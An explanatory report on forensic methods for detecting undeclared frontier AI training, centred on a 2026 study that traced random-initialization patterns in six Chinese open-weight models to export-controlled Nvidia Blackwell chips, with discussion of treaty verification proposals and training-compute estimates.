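# Using forensic analysis of AI models to detect undeclared frontier training

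## What is undeclared frontier training, and what could a finished model reveal about it?

Undeclared frontier training means building an AI model at or near the limit of current ability while hiding the work, or its true size, from an authority with a right to know. No such international authority exists yet, so the term comes mostly from proposals for future treaties. A similar problem already exists, however, when developers train models on advanced American chips that US export rules aim to keep from them. Forensic analysis means trying to work out from a finished model how its developer made it. Its first large public test came in November 2026, when a study linked six Chinese open-weight models to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

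### From random numbers to a finished model

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Before training starts, the developer sets the weights to random values, a step called initialization. A random-number generator draws these values, and a single number, the seed, determines which values it draws.

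Pre-training comes next. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training software measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The developer repeats this over trillions of fragments. In post-training, the developer keeps adjusting the same weights, using examples of good answers or rewards for correctly solved problems, until the model is a usable assistant. Training changes the weights' starting values in many small steps without erasing them first, so an investigator might hope to find traces of them in the final weights.

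Many developers keep the finished weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, making their models open-weight. Anyone with a copy can examine every number in it without the developer's consent or knowledge, whereas a customer of a closed model sees only its answers. A leak, a theft or a military capture could also give an investigator closed weights, but no inspectorate can plan on that.

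Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most powerful models of 2024 took about 10^25 FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by a panel of independent scientists, estimates that training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. If that pace has held, we can extrapolate that a frontier model of late 2026 takes somewhat more than 10^26 FLOP.

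An Nvidia H100, the usual yardstick, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run cluster might sustain 40 percent of that. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would need about a month to perform 10^25 FLOP, and a hundred thousand would need six or seven weeks for a run sixteen times larger. People think outsiders could police training on this scale only because it needs buildings, electricity and a great deal of money. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

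Published FLOP figures normally describe only the final training run, which produced the released weights. They usually leave out the compute used for earlier experiments and failed runs, and for any data the developer generated with other models.

### Two sets of rules

Training is undeclared only if some rule requires a declaration. Wasil and colleagues describe two violations that a future treaty would have to detect: training runs above an agreed FLOP threshold and training runs without a licence. Each party to such a treaty would declare its chips and its training. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, a verifier must then confirm that the declared computing was used as the party said, and rule out undeclared computing, whether in a known data centre whose hours are not fully accounted for or in a hidden one.

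Suppose the threshold were 10^26 FLOP. A party might leave a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP undeclared, or declare it as 8 × 10^25. If the party later released the model, outsiders could estimate the compute used to train it and compare the estimate with the party's declarations. The threshold is also a crude measure. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) treat the size of pre-training as only sometimes a proxy for danger, and they allow that future agreements may also have to cover post-training and inference.

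US export controls, by contrast, restrict the movement of chips and don't limit how large a model anyone may train. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the most advanced Nvidia processor that Chinese buyers can obtain under licence is the H200. A Chinese company that trains a very large commercial model on licensed H200s, and complies with the licence, breaks no US export rule by the training alone. If the same company trains a modest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, someone has broken the law, but it may be a reseller in a third country who had no involvement with the model.

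Even the newest measure follows this pattern. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department required licences for chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, a move against Chinese firms that use American chips in foreign data centres. So a treaty inspector would mainly want to know how much computing a model took, while an export investigator would want to know which chips trained it and how they got there.

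### Where the international talks stand

No treaty in force requires states to declare training runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the EU, the US and China all have laws or initiatives that include self-reporting by AI developers, but those developers report to their own regulators. These schemes therefore give neither the US nor China a declaration by the other to check.

The nearest thing to a negotiation is the dialogue that the US and Chinese governments announced in September 2026. By late November it had produced an agreement to open a channel for AI incidents, but nothing on declaring training. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the first session in September, according to the Taiwanese press report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on the incident channel and on a dialogue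 to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The main difference between their texts is that the Americans wrote "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese wrote "AI". Neither quoted passage mentions thresholds, chips or training runs.

The agenda for the next round did not go much further. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account with ties to Chinese state television, expected three topics: a shared grading of AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how fast, and the inclusion of more countries in the discussion. The reporting rules would cover events such as a model escaping control, so a government that quietly trained a large model without mishap would have nothing to report. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* also thought that incident notification was possible but that comprehensive governance was out of reach for now. One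 of them, Paul Triolo, said each government would first need a domestic system that requires its companies to report.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement. TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI but contained no major breakthrough. The two sides set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November.

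None of this looks like the start of an arms control treaty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called such a treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and Trump has said that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. For now, then, export control is the only one of the two regimes in which a forensic finding could be evidence of a legal breach. The treaty case is still worth working through because verification methods take years to develop, and governments may hesitate to sign rules that nobody knows how to check.

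### What the verification proposals look at

Most research on how to verify compliance with an AI treaty has focused on hardware. The table lists four of the main proposals and the role of finished models in each.

| Proposal | Main sources of evidence | Place of finished models |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence; inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers; location tracking and automatic reporting in chips | None of the ten methods examines them |
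| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Chip tracking, accounts of what data centres did with their chips, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers | Objects of agreed evaluations, run with the owner's cooperation |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Security features in chips, taps on the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence agencies | Checks that a declared model came from its declared training; open-source information serves as a supplement |
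| UN Scientific Advisory Board, 2025 | Computing power above all, through audits, software records, hardware mechanisms and whistleblowers | Evaluation results; tools for reading a model's inner workings rated as inadequate |

The UN board gives several reasons for starting with chips. Frontier training requires them, and large clusters of them are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. A government can deny someone chips, which is hard to do with a public algorithm. Inspectors can count chips, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. The board also describes a scheme in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and data centres would check for the notification before supplying computing power. These notifications would be declarations that a forensic finding could contradict, but the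 scheme is only under discussion.

Compute accounting, which Scher and Thiergart describe, could let a regime check for forbidden training runs without examining any finished model. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and a verifier tests the register, for instance by re-running a sample of the recorded work on machines that both sides trust. The data centre then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The method depends on knowing where the chips are, so Scher and Thiergart focus on tracking chips from the factory onwards. They expect less from searching for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at spreading one run over many sites and a hidden site of modest size may be hard to spot.

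Wasil and colleagues concede that the methods a state can use without the other side's consent do poorly against determined concealment, such as underground data centres, shell companies, older chips and doctored logs. Finished models might help because none of these tricks changes the final weights. If the developer publishes the weights or they leak, an investigator can examine them without anyone's permission. Baker and colleagues rank open-source information among the less robust supplements to their six main layers, and published weights would presumably belong there. All four proposals predate the Blackwell study, so the fact that they don't discuss hardware traces in weights is not evidence against the method.

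The UN board's low opinion of interpretability does not rule out forensic analysis either. Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model computes and why. A forensic examiner has a narrower task, which does not require understanding the model.

A harder objection is about timing. Wasil and colleagues want verification to give reliable warnings before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. Model forensics is too late almost by definition, because the examiner can start only once the model exists and has reached the outside world, when the developer may have been using it for months. The findings could still support a penalty or an inspection, or deter the next violation, but they could not stop the training run that produced the model.

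### Questions the weights might answer, and questions they cannot

Three things about a model's origin may leave marks that an examiner can read.

Random-number generators on different types of chip can produce slightly different patterns in a model's starting values, and enough of a pattern may survive training to serve as a hardware fingerprint. This fingerprint would identify only the type of chip that generated the starting values. A developer could in principle generate them on one machine and do most of the training on thousands of others of a different make.

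A model's published files show exactly how many weights it has, but not how much text the developer processed during training. The amount of computing used depends on both, so any estimate of it requires outside assumptions about the data or an inference from how capable the model is.

A finished model can contain evidence of whose model it was built from. If a developer trains an existing model a little further, the new weights stay close to the original ones, so comparing the two can show that one model came from the other. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, is harder to prove because it copies no weights.

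Other questions cannot be answered from the weights, however good the methods become. A Blackwell chip performs the same arithmetic in Shenzhen as in Malaysia, whether its operator bought it, rented it or had it smuggled in, so investigators cannot tell from the weights where the chips were, who owned them or what licence covered them. They also cannot tell when training took place, except that it ended before the model's release. In export cases the date can matter as much as the chip, because a Chinese firm that could rent chips in a foreign data centre in early 2026 may no longer be able to after the rule of 16 November. An investigator who finds a Blackwell fingerprint in a Chinese model therefore still has to choose between several explanations, some of them lawful. To do that she needs shipping records, invoices, satellite images and people willing to talk, which are the sources that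 the verification proposals relied on from the start.

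## Can a model's weights show which chips it was made on?

Will DePue, an engineer who left OpenAI earlier in 2026 and founded Unemployment Labs, published the Blackwell study on 12 November as *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. In press accounts, Claburn calls Unemployment Labs a consultancy (*Chinese AI labs are training models on Nvidia's Blackwell despite export controls*), while Fernholz calls it a nonprofit research group (*Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*). DePue searched the weights of Chinese companies' publicly released models for remains of the random numbers that training started from, and used no leaked documents or insider accounts.

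DePue found patterns that fit Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Earlier models from the same four companies had patterns that fit Hopper, the previous generation of Nvidia chips, which includes the H100. Exporting a Blackwell chip to China requires a US licence, and nobody has reported such a licence.

| Model | Release | Processors in the matching layout | Nvidia chips with that layout | Company's latest model with a Hopper pattern |
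|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 148 | B200, B300 | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 152 | GB200, GB300 | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) |
| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | 148 | B200, B300 | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 152 | GB200, GB300 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) |
| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant) | October 2026 | 152 | GB200, GB300 | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) |
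| Kimi K3.1-Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 152 | GB200, GB300 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) |

The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all still fit Hopper.

### How the chip decides where each random number lands

A graphics chip, or GPU, is fast because it runs many small tasks, called threads, at once. The threads run on processors that Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using…*, Hopper chips have 132 of these processors, B-series Blackwells have 148 and GB-series Blackwells have 152, and each processor runs 2,048 threads on a large weight matrix.

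The full Hopper die has 144 processors, but Nvidia switches some off so that it can still sell dies with manufacturing faults. Cankaya (2026) points out in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that the number left on is the same for every chip of a given product. The count therefore identifies a product line but never an individual chip.

Most developers build their models in PyTorch, a free software framework. When PyTorch fills a new weight matrix on a GPU, it draws the random values with an algorithm called Philox. Philox computes each number directly from a seed, a stream number and a position within that stream, whereas many generators compute each number from the one before and so must work in sequence. Each thread gets its own stream and can compute its numbers without waiting for the others.

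The chip affects the result through the way PyTorch divides the work among threads. Each thread writes its first number at the position that matches its rank, then skips ahead by the total number of threads to write each later number, until the end of the matrix. Markus Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* repeats an example from DePue. With 48 threads, thread 1 fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 threads, it puts the same three numbers at positions 1, 41 and 81. The two matrices agree in their first 40 positions and nowhere after that. Position 49, for instance, holds thread 1's second number in the 48-thread matrix and thread 9's second number in the 40-thread matrix.

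The same thing happens on real chips with bigger numbers. PyTorch's code caps the number of threads at the chip's processor count times the threads each processor can run. Multiplying the processor count by 2,048 gives a thread count for each group of chips. The table shows what each group would write at position 310,000 of a large matrix if all started from the same seed.

| Chips | Processors | Threads | Number written at position 310,000 |
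|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H800, H200 | 132 | 270,336 | Thread 39,664's second number |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | Thread 6,896's second number |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | Thread 310,000's first number |

A large model's biggest matrices hold many millions of values, so almost every value in them depends on the processor count. All these chips produce the same bell curve of starting values, and only the order of the values within the matrix differs, so Tom's Hardware was slightly off in describing DePue as matching the statistical distribution of the weights.

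PyTorch users had already run into this effect and found it a nuisance. In a 2025 PyTorch forum post, *Why is torch.rand different on different devices for big indices*, a user gave the same seed to an Nvidia 3090 and an A100 and printed four neighbouring values from each. Only the first two matched, and the break came after value number 125,952, which is the 3090's thread count. In another forum discussion, *A6000 produce wrong results*, a user complained of different results on two cards and learned that PyTorch does not guarantee the same random numbers across GPU models. DePue's contribution was to use the effect to identify the chip from the numbers.

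### Why starting values survive training

The clearest examples of starting weights that survive training are in a language model's embedding table, which has one row of weights for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Developers usually leave spare rows for tokens they may want later, and some tokens never appear in the training text. The rows for these unused tokens can keep their starting values down to the last bit.

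Other weights keep at best a faint resemblance to their starting values, but statistical tests can detect a resemblance far too weak to see in a plot. Suppose an examiner compares a million weights with a million candidate starting values and finds a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match. If the two sets were unrelated, the correlation would typically differ from zero by only about 0.001 (one divided by the square root of a million), so 0.05 is fifty times what chance would typically produce. Comparing more weights makes a correlation of the same size stronger evidence.

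### The search for seed and layout

The examiner doesn't know the seed or the chip, so she guesses both. For each guess, she computes the values the chip would have produced and compares them with the published weights. The surviving values match if the seed and the chip's thread count are both right; otherwise the comparison gives noise.

DePue tried roughly 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout in this way. When he found settings that fit, he tested them again on weights he had kept out of the search, which guards against settings that fit only the sample used to find them.

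With 6 trillion tries, some wrong guesses will look good by luck. One standard deviation, or sigma, is the typical size of a random fluctuation. The largest of N random results is about √(2 ln N) sigma, which is 7.7 sigma for 6 trillion tries. This agrees with the figure of about 8 sigma that Unemployment Labs gives for the best match expected by chance. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test that DePue reported reached 20. If his statistical model is sound, luck is not a serious explanation at these levels, but sigma figures cannot rule out that a different chip produces the same layout.

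### Tests on physical chips

For two of the six models, DePue also checked the match on real Blackwell hardware. The best test compared DeepSeek-V3, which the company says it trained on H800s, with the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because he recovered the same seed from both. Any difference in how their starting values were arranged therefore had to come from something else, and the processor count was the obvious candidate.

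DePue ran an unmodified copy of PyTorch on an H100 and a B300. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the counts in *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell*. The H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving starting values of DeepSeek-V3, and the B300 could not. Of the 469 rows of weights he had selected from V4-Flash, the B300 reproduced 445 bit for bit. Another 16 were highly correlated with its output, and training had partly altered the remaining 8. The H100 gave no such matches for V4-Flash. Changing the seed by one also broke the matches.

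The third machine was a rented GB200, which reproduced all 13 surviving rows that DePue tested from Kimi K3, a much smaller sample than for V4-Flash. *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, from the Vietnamese news site Soha, describes the agreement as a very high correlation, which is a weaker claim than bit-for-bit identity. The four other models have no reported test on a physical Blackwell chip, so the evidence for them comes from the computed search.

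### Models whose hardware is public

DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had announced what hardware they used, and the results matched the announcement every time. For example, the technical report for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra names the GB200 for one phase of training, and the model's weights fit a chip with 152 processors, which is the number the GB200 has. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 provides a rough check of whether the method wrongly finds Nvidia patterns in models trained on other hardware. Meituan says it trained the model entirely on another type of specialised AI chip, and DePue found no Nvidia pattern in it.

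Getting 24 out of 24 cases right is a good result, but the sample is small. A method that was wrong one time in ten would still pass such a test about 8 percent of the time. More known cases would help, but developers seldom disclose which chips they used. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* reports this pattern among the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its site, the main one for sharing open models, as of May 2026. The companies that do announce their chips presumably have the least to hide, so the 24 may not resemble the cases an investigator would care about.

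The fingerprint alone cannot show which chips trained a model, because it comes from the chips that produced the starting values. Developers who announce their hardware normally mean the chips that did the training, so the 24 agreements in the check suggest that developers who are open about their hardware usually use the same type of chip for both.

### The AMD alternative

DePue found that AMD's MI300X, a rival AI chip that also runs PyTorch, can produce the Blackwell layouts. It normally runs with 304 active processors, which AMD calls compute units. When he left only 148 or 152 of them active on a physical MI300X, he got the same arrangement of numbers as on the Nvidia chips.

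For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DePue could rule AMD out by looking at the values themselves. Nvidia and AMD chips give very slightly different answers to some of the same calculations. Among the surviving values in V4-Flash, he found 377 for which the two would disagree. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia, none matched AMD, and 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had changed them slightly.

Kasanmascheff reports that DePue could not settle the question in this way for the other five models. His argument for them is that AMD chips are unlikely, because every AMD chip in the cluster that produced the starting values would have needed the same unusual setting. That seems right for MiniMax-M3, since 148 is a strange number of units to choose. The argument is a little weaker for the four models with the 152 layout, because 152 is half of 304, and dividing a chip into two equal parts would give that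 number without anyone intending to imitate another chip. Nothing else suggests that these companies used AMD chips in that way. A technical report from any of them that named its hardware could settle the point, and so could more surviving values.

DePue notes that the AMD hardware in question also needs a US licence for China, so either explanation would mean access to restricted chips. If the chips were AMD's, however, the case would concern AMD's customers rather than Nvidia's.

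### From the starting chip to the training chip

DePue writes in his summary that the fingerprint from the starting values "supports, without proving" the inference that Blackwell chips also did the training. His list of main findings describes the six models as "Blackwell-trained" without that qualification, as did much of the press. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* also reported that developers had trained most of the models on a mix of Hopper and Blackwell chips, although DePue found such a mixture in only one.

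The case for the inference is mostly practical. A training program normally begins by generating the starting values, on the machines the developer has set aside for the job. Any GPU can generate random numbers, so a company would have little reason to use scarce Blackwell chips for that alone. Four companies also moved from one pattern to the other within about six months, as one would expect if each had received new hardware and started its next model on it.

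The fingerprint may not identify every type of chip used in training, because developers do move models between machines. Hugging Face notes that DeepSeek is widely reported to train on Huawei's Ascend chips, although it has not disclosed this in its documentation. If the reports are true, DeepSeek could have started a model on Blackwells and done some of the training on Ascends, and the surviving rows would look the same as if it had used only Blackwells. Fernholz, writing for TechCrunch, likewise cautions that the result does not show that developers trained these models entirely on Nvidia chips. DePue's estimates of how many chips each run took are based on the size of the models, not the fingerprint, and assume that each run used only one type of chip.

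A model can also inherit its fingerprint from an earlier model. Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as Kimi K3, and DePue thinks it may be K3 with further post-training, so the six models may represent only five separate pretraining runs. Because K3's weights are public, a university in Brazil could fine-tune them and publish the result, which might show a Blackwell pattern even if the university had never used a Blackwell chip. An examiner has to find out whether a model was derived from another before she can say whose chips produced the pattern.

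One model can contain more than one pattern, as does Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot posted six weeks before K3. Most of it uses the older weights that fit Hopper, but a small part fits the B200 or B300. Moonshot probably created that part from scratch and added it to the older model. K3 fits the GB200 or GB300, so Moonshot seems to have had access to two kinds of Blackwell machine by the summer of 2026. DeepSeek's two April models show the same split.

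### Rounding errors as a second trace

The small disagreements between Nvidia and AMD chips are one example of how the same calculation can give different results on different chips, which might in principle reveal the chips used to train a model. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. With three digits, 100 plus 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU adds millions of products in parallel, in an order that depends partly on its circuits and partly on its software. Chipmakers can also choose their own approximations for some functions, such as logarithms and cosines, which may be why the AMD and Nvidia values differed.

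Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied how consistent these errors are when a trained model answers questions. He ran the same model on the same inputs many times and got bit-for-bit identical results, as long as the type of chip, the software versions, the number format and the way of splitting the model across chips stayed fixed. Two A100 cards from different cloud companies also gave identical results. Results varied randomly only in a few routines, where the order of addition depended on which part of the chip finished first. He then wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact output of four types of Nvidia GPU, including the A100 and H100. Each type produces its own errors, so the errors can help identify the hardware and software that ran the model.

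*Hawkeye*, a framework presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, covers both training and inference. It reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia GPUs exactly on a CPU by copying how the chips' matrix units round and the order in which they add. The tests covered three generations of Nvidia GPUs, including Hopper but not Blackwell.

Both methods need records that a developer hiding a training run will not supply. Cankaya's checker repeats a calculation that the chips' owner has described, so the model, inputs and software are known. To repeat part of a training run, the checker would need the same data in the same order and the state of the model when that part began. Such checks suit a treaty party that wants to prove its account of a declared run, which is the task Baker and colleagues assign to finished models. DePue needed no one's cooperation because the only unknowns in a model's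 starting values are the seed and the layout, and there are few enough combinations for a computer to try them all.

### Where the method gives no answer

Investigators can learn much less from a Hopper pattern than from a Blackwell one. The H800, the H200 and the version of the H100 in large servers all run 132 processors, so they leave the same layout and the fingerprint cannot tell them apart. The US barred exports of the H100 to China in 2022, and Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market. DePue's table lists the H800 for DeepSeek-V3 and the older Kimi models based on what the companies disclosed. The fingerprint also cannot tell a B200 from a B300, or a GB200 from a GB300, because those pairs differ in features such as memory, which do not affect where random numbers land.

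The method needs published weights and a developer whose software divides the random numbers the way PyTorch does on a GPU. Even then, it may find nothing. DePue recovered no signature from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later relative of the model that gave him his best result. A model may never have had a signature, or its developer may have removed it, so a missing signature does not clear the developer of suspicion.

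In February 2026, two months before DeepSeek released V4, a senior American official said that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips and would probably remove the technical indicators of this, according to The Business Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official did not explain what those indicators were. If he meant anything like DePue's pattern, DeepSeek left it in V4. The lack of a detectable pattern in V4.1-Flash does not prove that the company had since noticed it. But every developer can now read how the method works, so it will probably succeed less often on future models than on those released before November.

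### What outsiders have confirmed

DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently checked his results, but he has not named them, and both companies compete with the ones he wrote about. Soha reports that DePue has made his code public. Soha also cites a 14 November analysis by the site New Runtime, which found that the public repository held data for five sets of weights but nothing yet for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro. Kasanmascheff adds that DePue offers reviewers his scripts, rows and test outputs on request. When Soha wrote, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs.

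Someone could close this gap quickly with the published weights, the recovered seed, an unmodified copy of PyTorch and a few hours on a rented B300 and H100. If the rows of V4-Flash came out differently, the study would lose its best evidence. Running the same test on DeepSeek-V4-Pro or MiniMax-M3 would add more, since DePue has reported no physical test of either.

The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) found no comment from any of the four developers in the sources it reviewed. Nvidia's best-known statement on the subject predates the study. In December 2025, after The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched" and said it had seen no substantiation, according to The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia calls report of China's DeepSeek using banned Blackwell chips 'far-fetched'*. That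 statement was about dismantled data centres and has no bearing on patterns in weights.

Claims that the US government made before the study appeared give it some outside support. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, probably to train its models. DePue's result matches both the chip generation and the type of machine that Kratsios named, because the pattern in Kimi K3 fits the GB200 or GB300 and excludes the B200 and B300. Kratsios published no technical evidence, and DePue knew of the allegation when he wrote. Still, DePue's search covered 6 trillion combinations and could easily have contradicted the allegation.

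## How much computing does a released model reveal, and how much does it leave out?

The hardware fingerprint identifies the type of chip but not how many were used. One rented Blackwell could leave the same pattern as ten thousand. To tell a small project from a frontier run, an investigator has to estimate how much arithmetic the training took, then work out how many chips could have done it in the time available. She can do this roughly for the final training run, but earlier experiments and discarded models leave almost nothing in the weights from which to estimate the computing they used.

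### Six operations per weight per token

Researchers usually estimate training compute with one line of arithmetic:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

"Parameters" is another word for weights, and the 6 comes from counting operations. To predict the next token, the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. The training software then works backwards through the model to find out how to change the weights. This backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward one, because the software has to calculate how each weight and each value passed between layers affected the error. That adds four operations per weight, for a total of six.

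Only the active parameters count because many large models use a small share of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, with most of its weights divided into groups called "experts". It uses only a few experts for each token, so about 37 billion weights are active at a time. An outsider can find this number for any open-weight model because the published files must specify how many experts to use for the model to run.

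The formula leaves out some computation, notably attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, so the omission is usually small but matters more for models trained on very long documents. Many developers of such models now use designs that skip most of the comparisons, so the formula is still accurate to within perhaps tens of percent.

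A second formula turns the operations into chips:

number of chips ≈ training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilization × length of the run)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is always well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

### The test on DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek has disclosed that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800 chips, which makes the model a good test. Multiplying six by 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An H800 peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training. At 35 percent utilization, the run would take about 2.6 million chip-hours, or roughly 2,000 chips running for eight weeks or 2,600 for six.

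Unemployment Labs did the same calculation and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips. Both ranges include DeepSeek's actual figure of 2,048. For that many chips, the formula implies a training time of about 54 days.

The agreement depends a good deal on the 35 percent assumption. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size and cost of training runs, assumes values from 15 to 35 percent for pre-training. The table shows what the same run would have required at other values in that range.

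| Utilization | Chip-hours | Chips for an eight-week run | Chips for a six-week run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.6 million | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| 25% | 3.7 million | 2,700 | 3,700 |
| 15% | 6.2 million | 4,600 | 6,100 |

An investigator who had picked 15 percent would have accused DeepSeek of using two or three times as many chips as it declared. If DePue chose 35 percent with V3 in mind, the match with V3 is not an independent test. Either way, V3 is only one model, trained on an older chip by engineers with a reputation for efficiency.

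Few other models can be tested this way, because the test needs published figures for the chips, the tokens and preferably the dates. Hugging Face could not determine even the type of training chip from public information for more than 40 percent of the models it studied.

### Chip counts for the 2026 models

DePue applied the formula to five of the six models with a Blackwell fingerprint. He left out Kimi K3.1-Pro, which probably reuses the pre-training of Kimi K3. He assumed 35 percent utilization for all five and a run of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. He also assumed that each developer trained its model on the type of chip that produced the starting values.

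| Model | Blackwell GPUs, best estimate | Range | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 | 8 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 | 10 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 | 16 |

The best estimates look more precise than they are. For Kimi K3, 2,000 chips working for three months do the same amount of computing as 3,000 working for two, so the difference between those chip counts reflects only the assumed length of the run. The wider ranges are more credible. According to The Vanguard, the study says its estimates rest on assumptions the weights cannot confirm and expresses no confidence in them.

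Many press accounts gave larger numbers than DePue's table, whose best estimates add up to 6,600 to 9,250 GPUs. Barik, in The Indian Express, reported about 12,000 for the five runs, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* and *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* both gave about 4,500 for Kimi K3 and 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

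The Vanguard reports that DePue revised his study on 12 November, the day it came out, which may explain the two sets of figures. The table is the better one to use, because it comes from the study itself and states its assumptions. The two figures for Kimi K3 differ by a factor of 1.8, measured from the middle of the table's range, and those for V4-Pro by only 1.3. A change in an assumption common to all the models, such as utilization, would have moved both by the same factor. So the two versions probably differ in something specific to each model, such as how much text it was trained on.

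Even the smaller total would equal the number of separate GPUs only if each run had its own cluster. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and Ling-3.1-flash share a layout, and their developers released them months apart. If the three companies rented from the same cloud provider, the same racks could have trained all three models in turn.

The two layouts suggest that DeepSeek had a larger stock of chips. V4-Flash and V4-Pro fit different Blackwell products, so if DeepSeek trained each model entirely on the type of chip it started with, it could not have used one cluster for both. It would have needed 3,000 to 4,000 Blackwells in all, even if it trained the models one after the other.

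Press reports from before the study suggest something of this size. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* relays a report by The Information, based on six people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek was training its next major model on thousands of Nvidia chips, mainly Blackwells. Kasanmascheff gives The Information's figure for DeepSeek's Blackwells as about 2,000. That is below DePue's best estimates but within his ranges, which for the two models together run from 1,000 to 10,500. Because the ranges are so wide, this agreement is weak support.

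### What the files leave open

An investigator can count a model's active parameters from its weights, but she needs other sources for the number of training tokens, the utilization and the length of the run.

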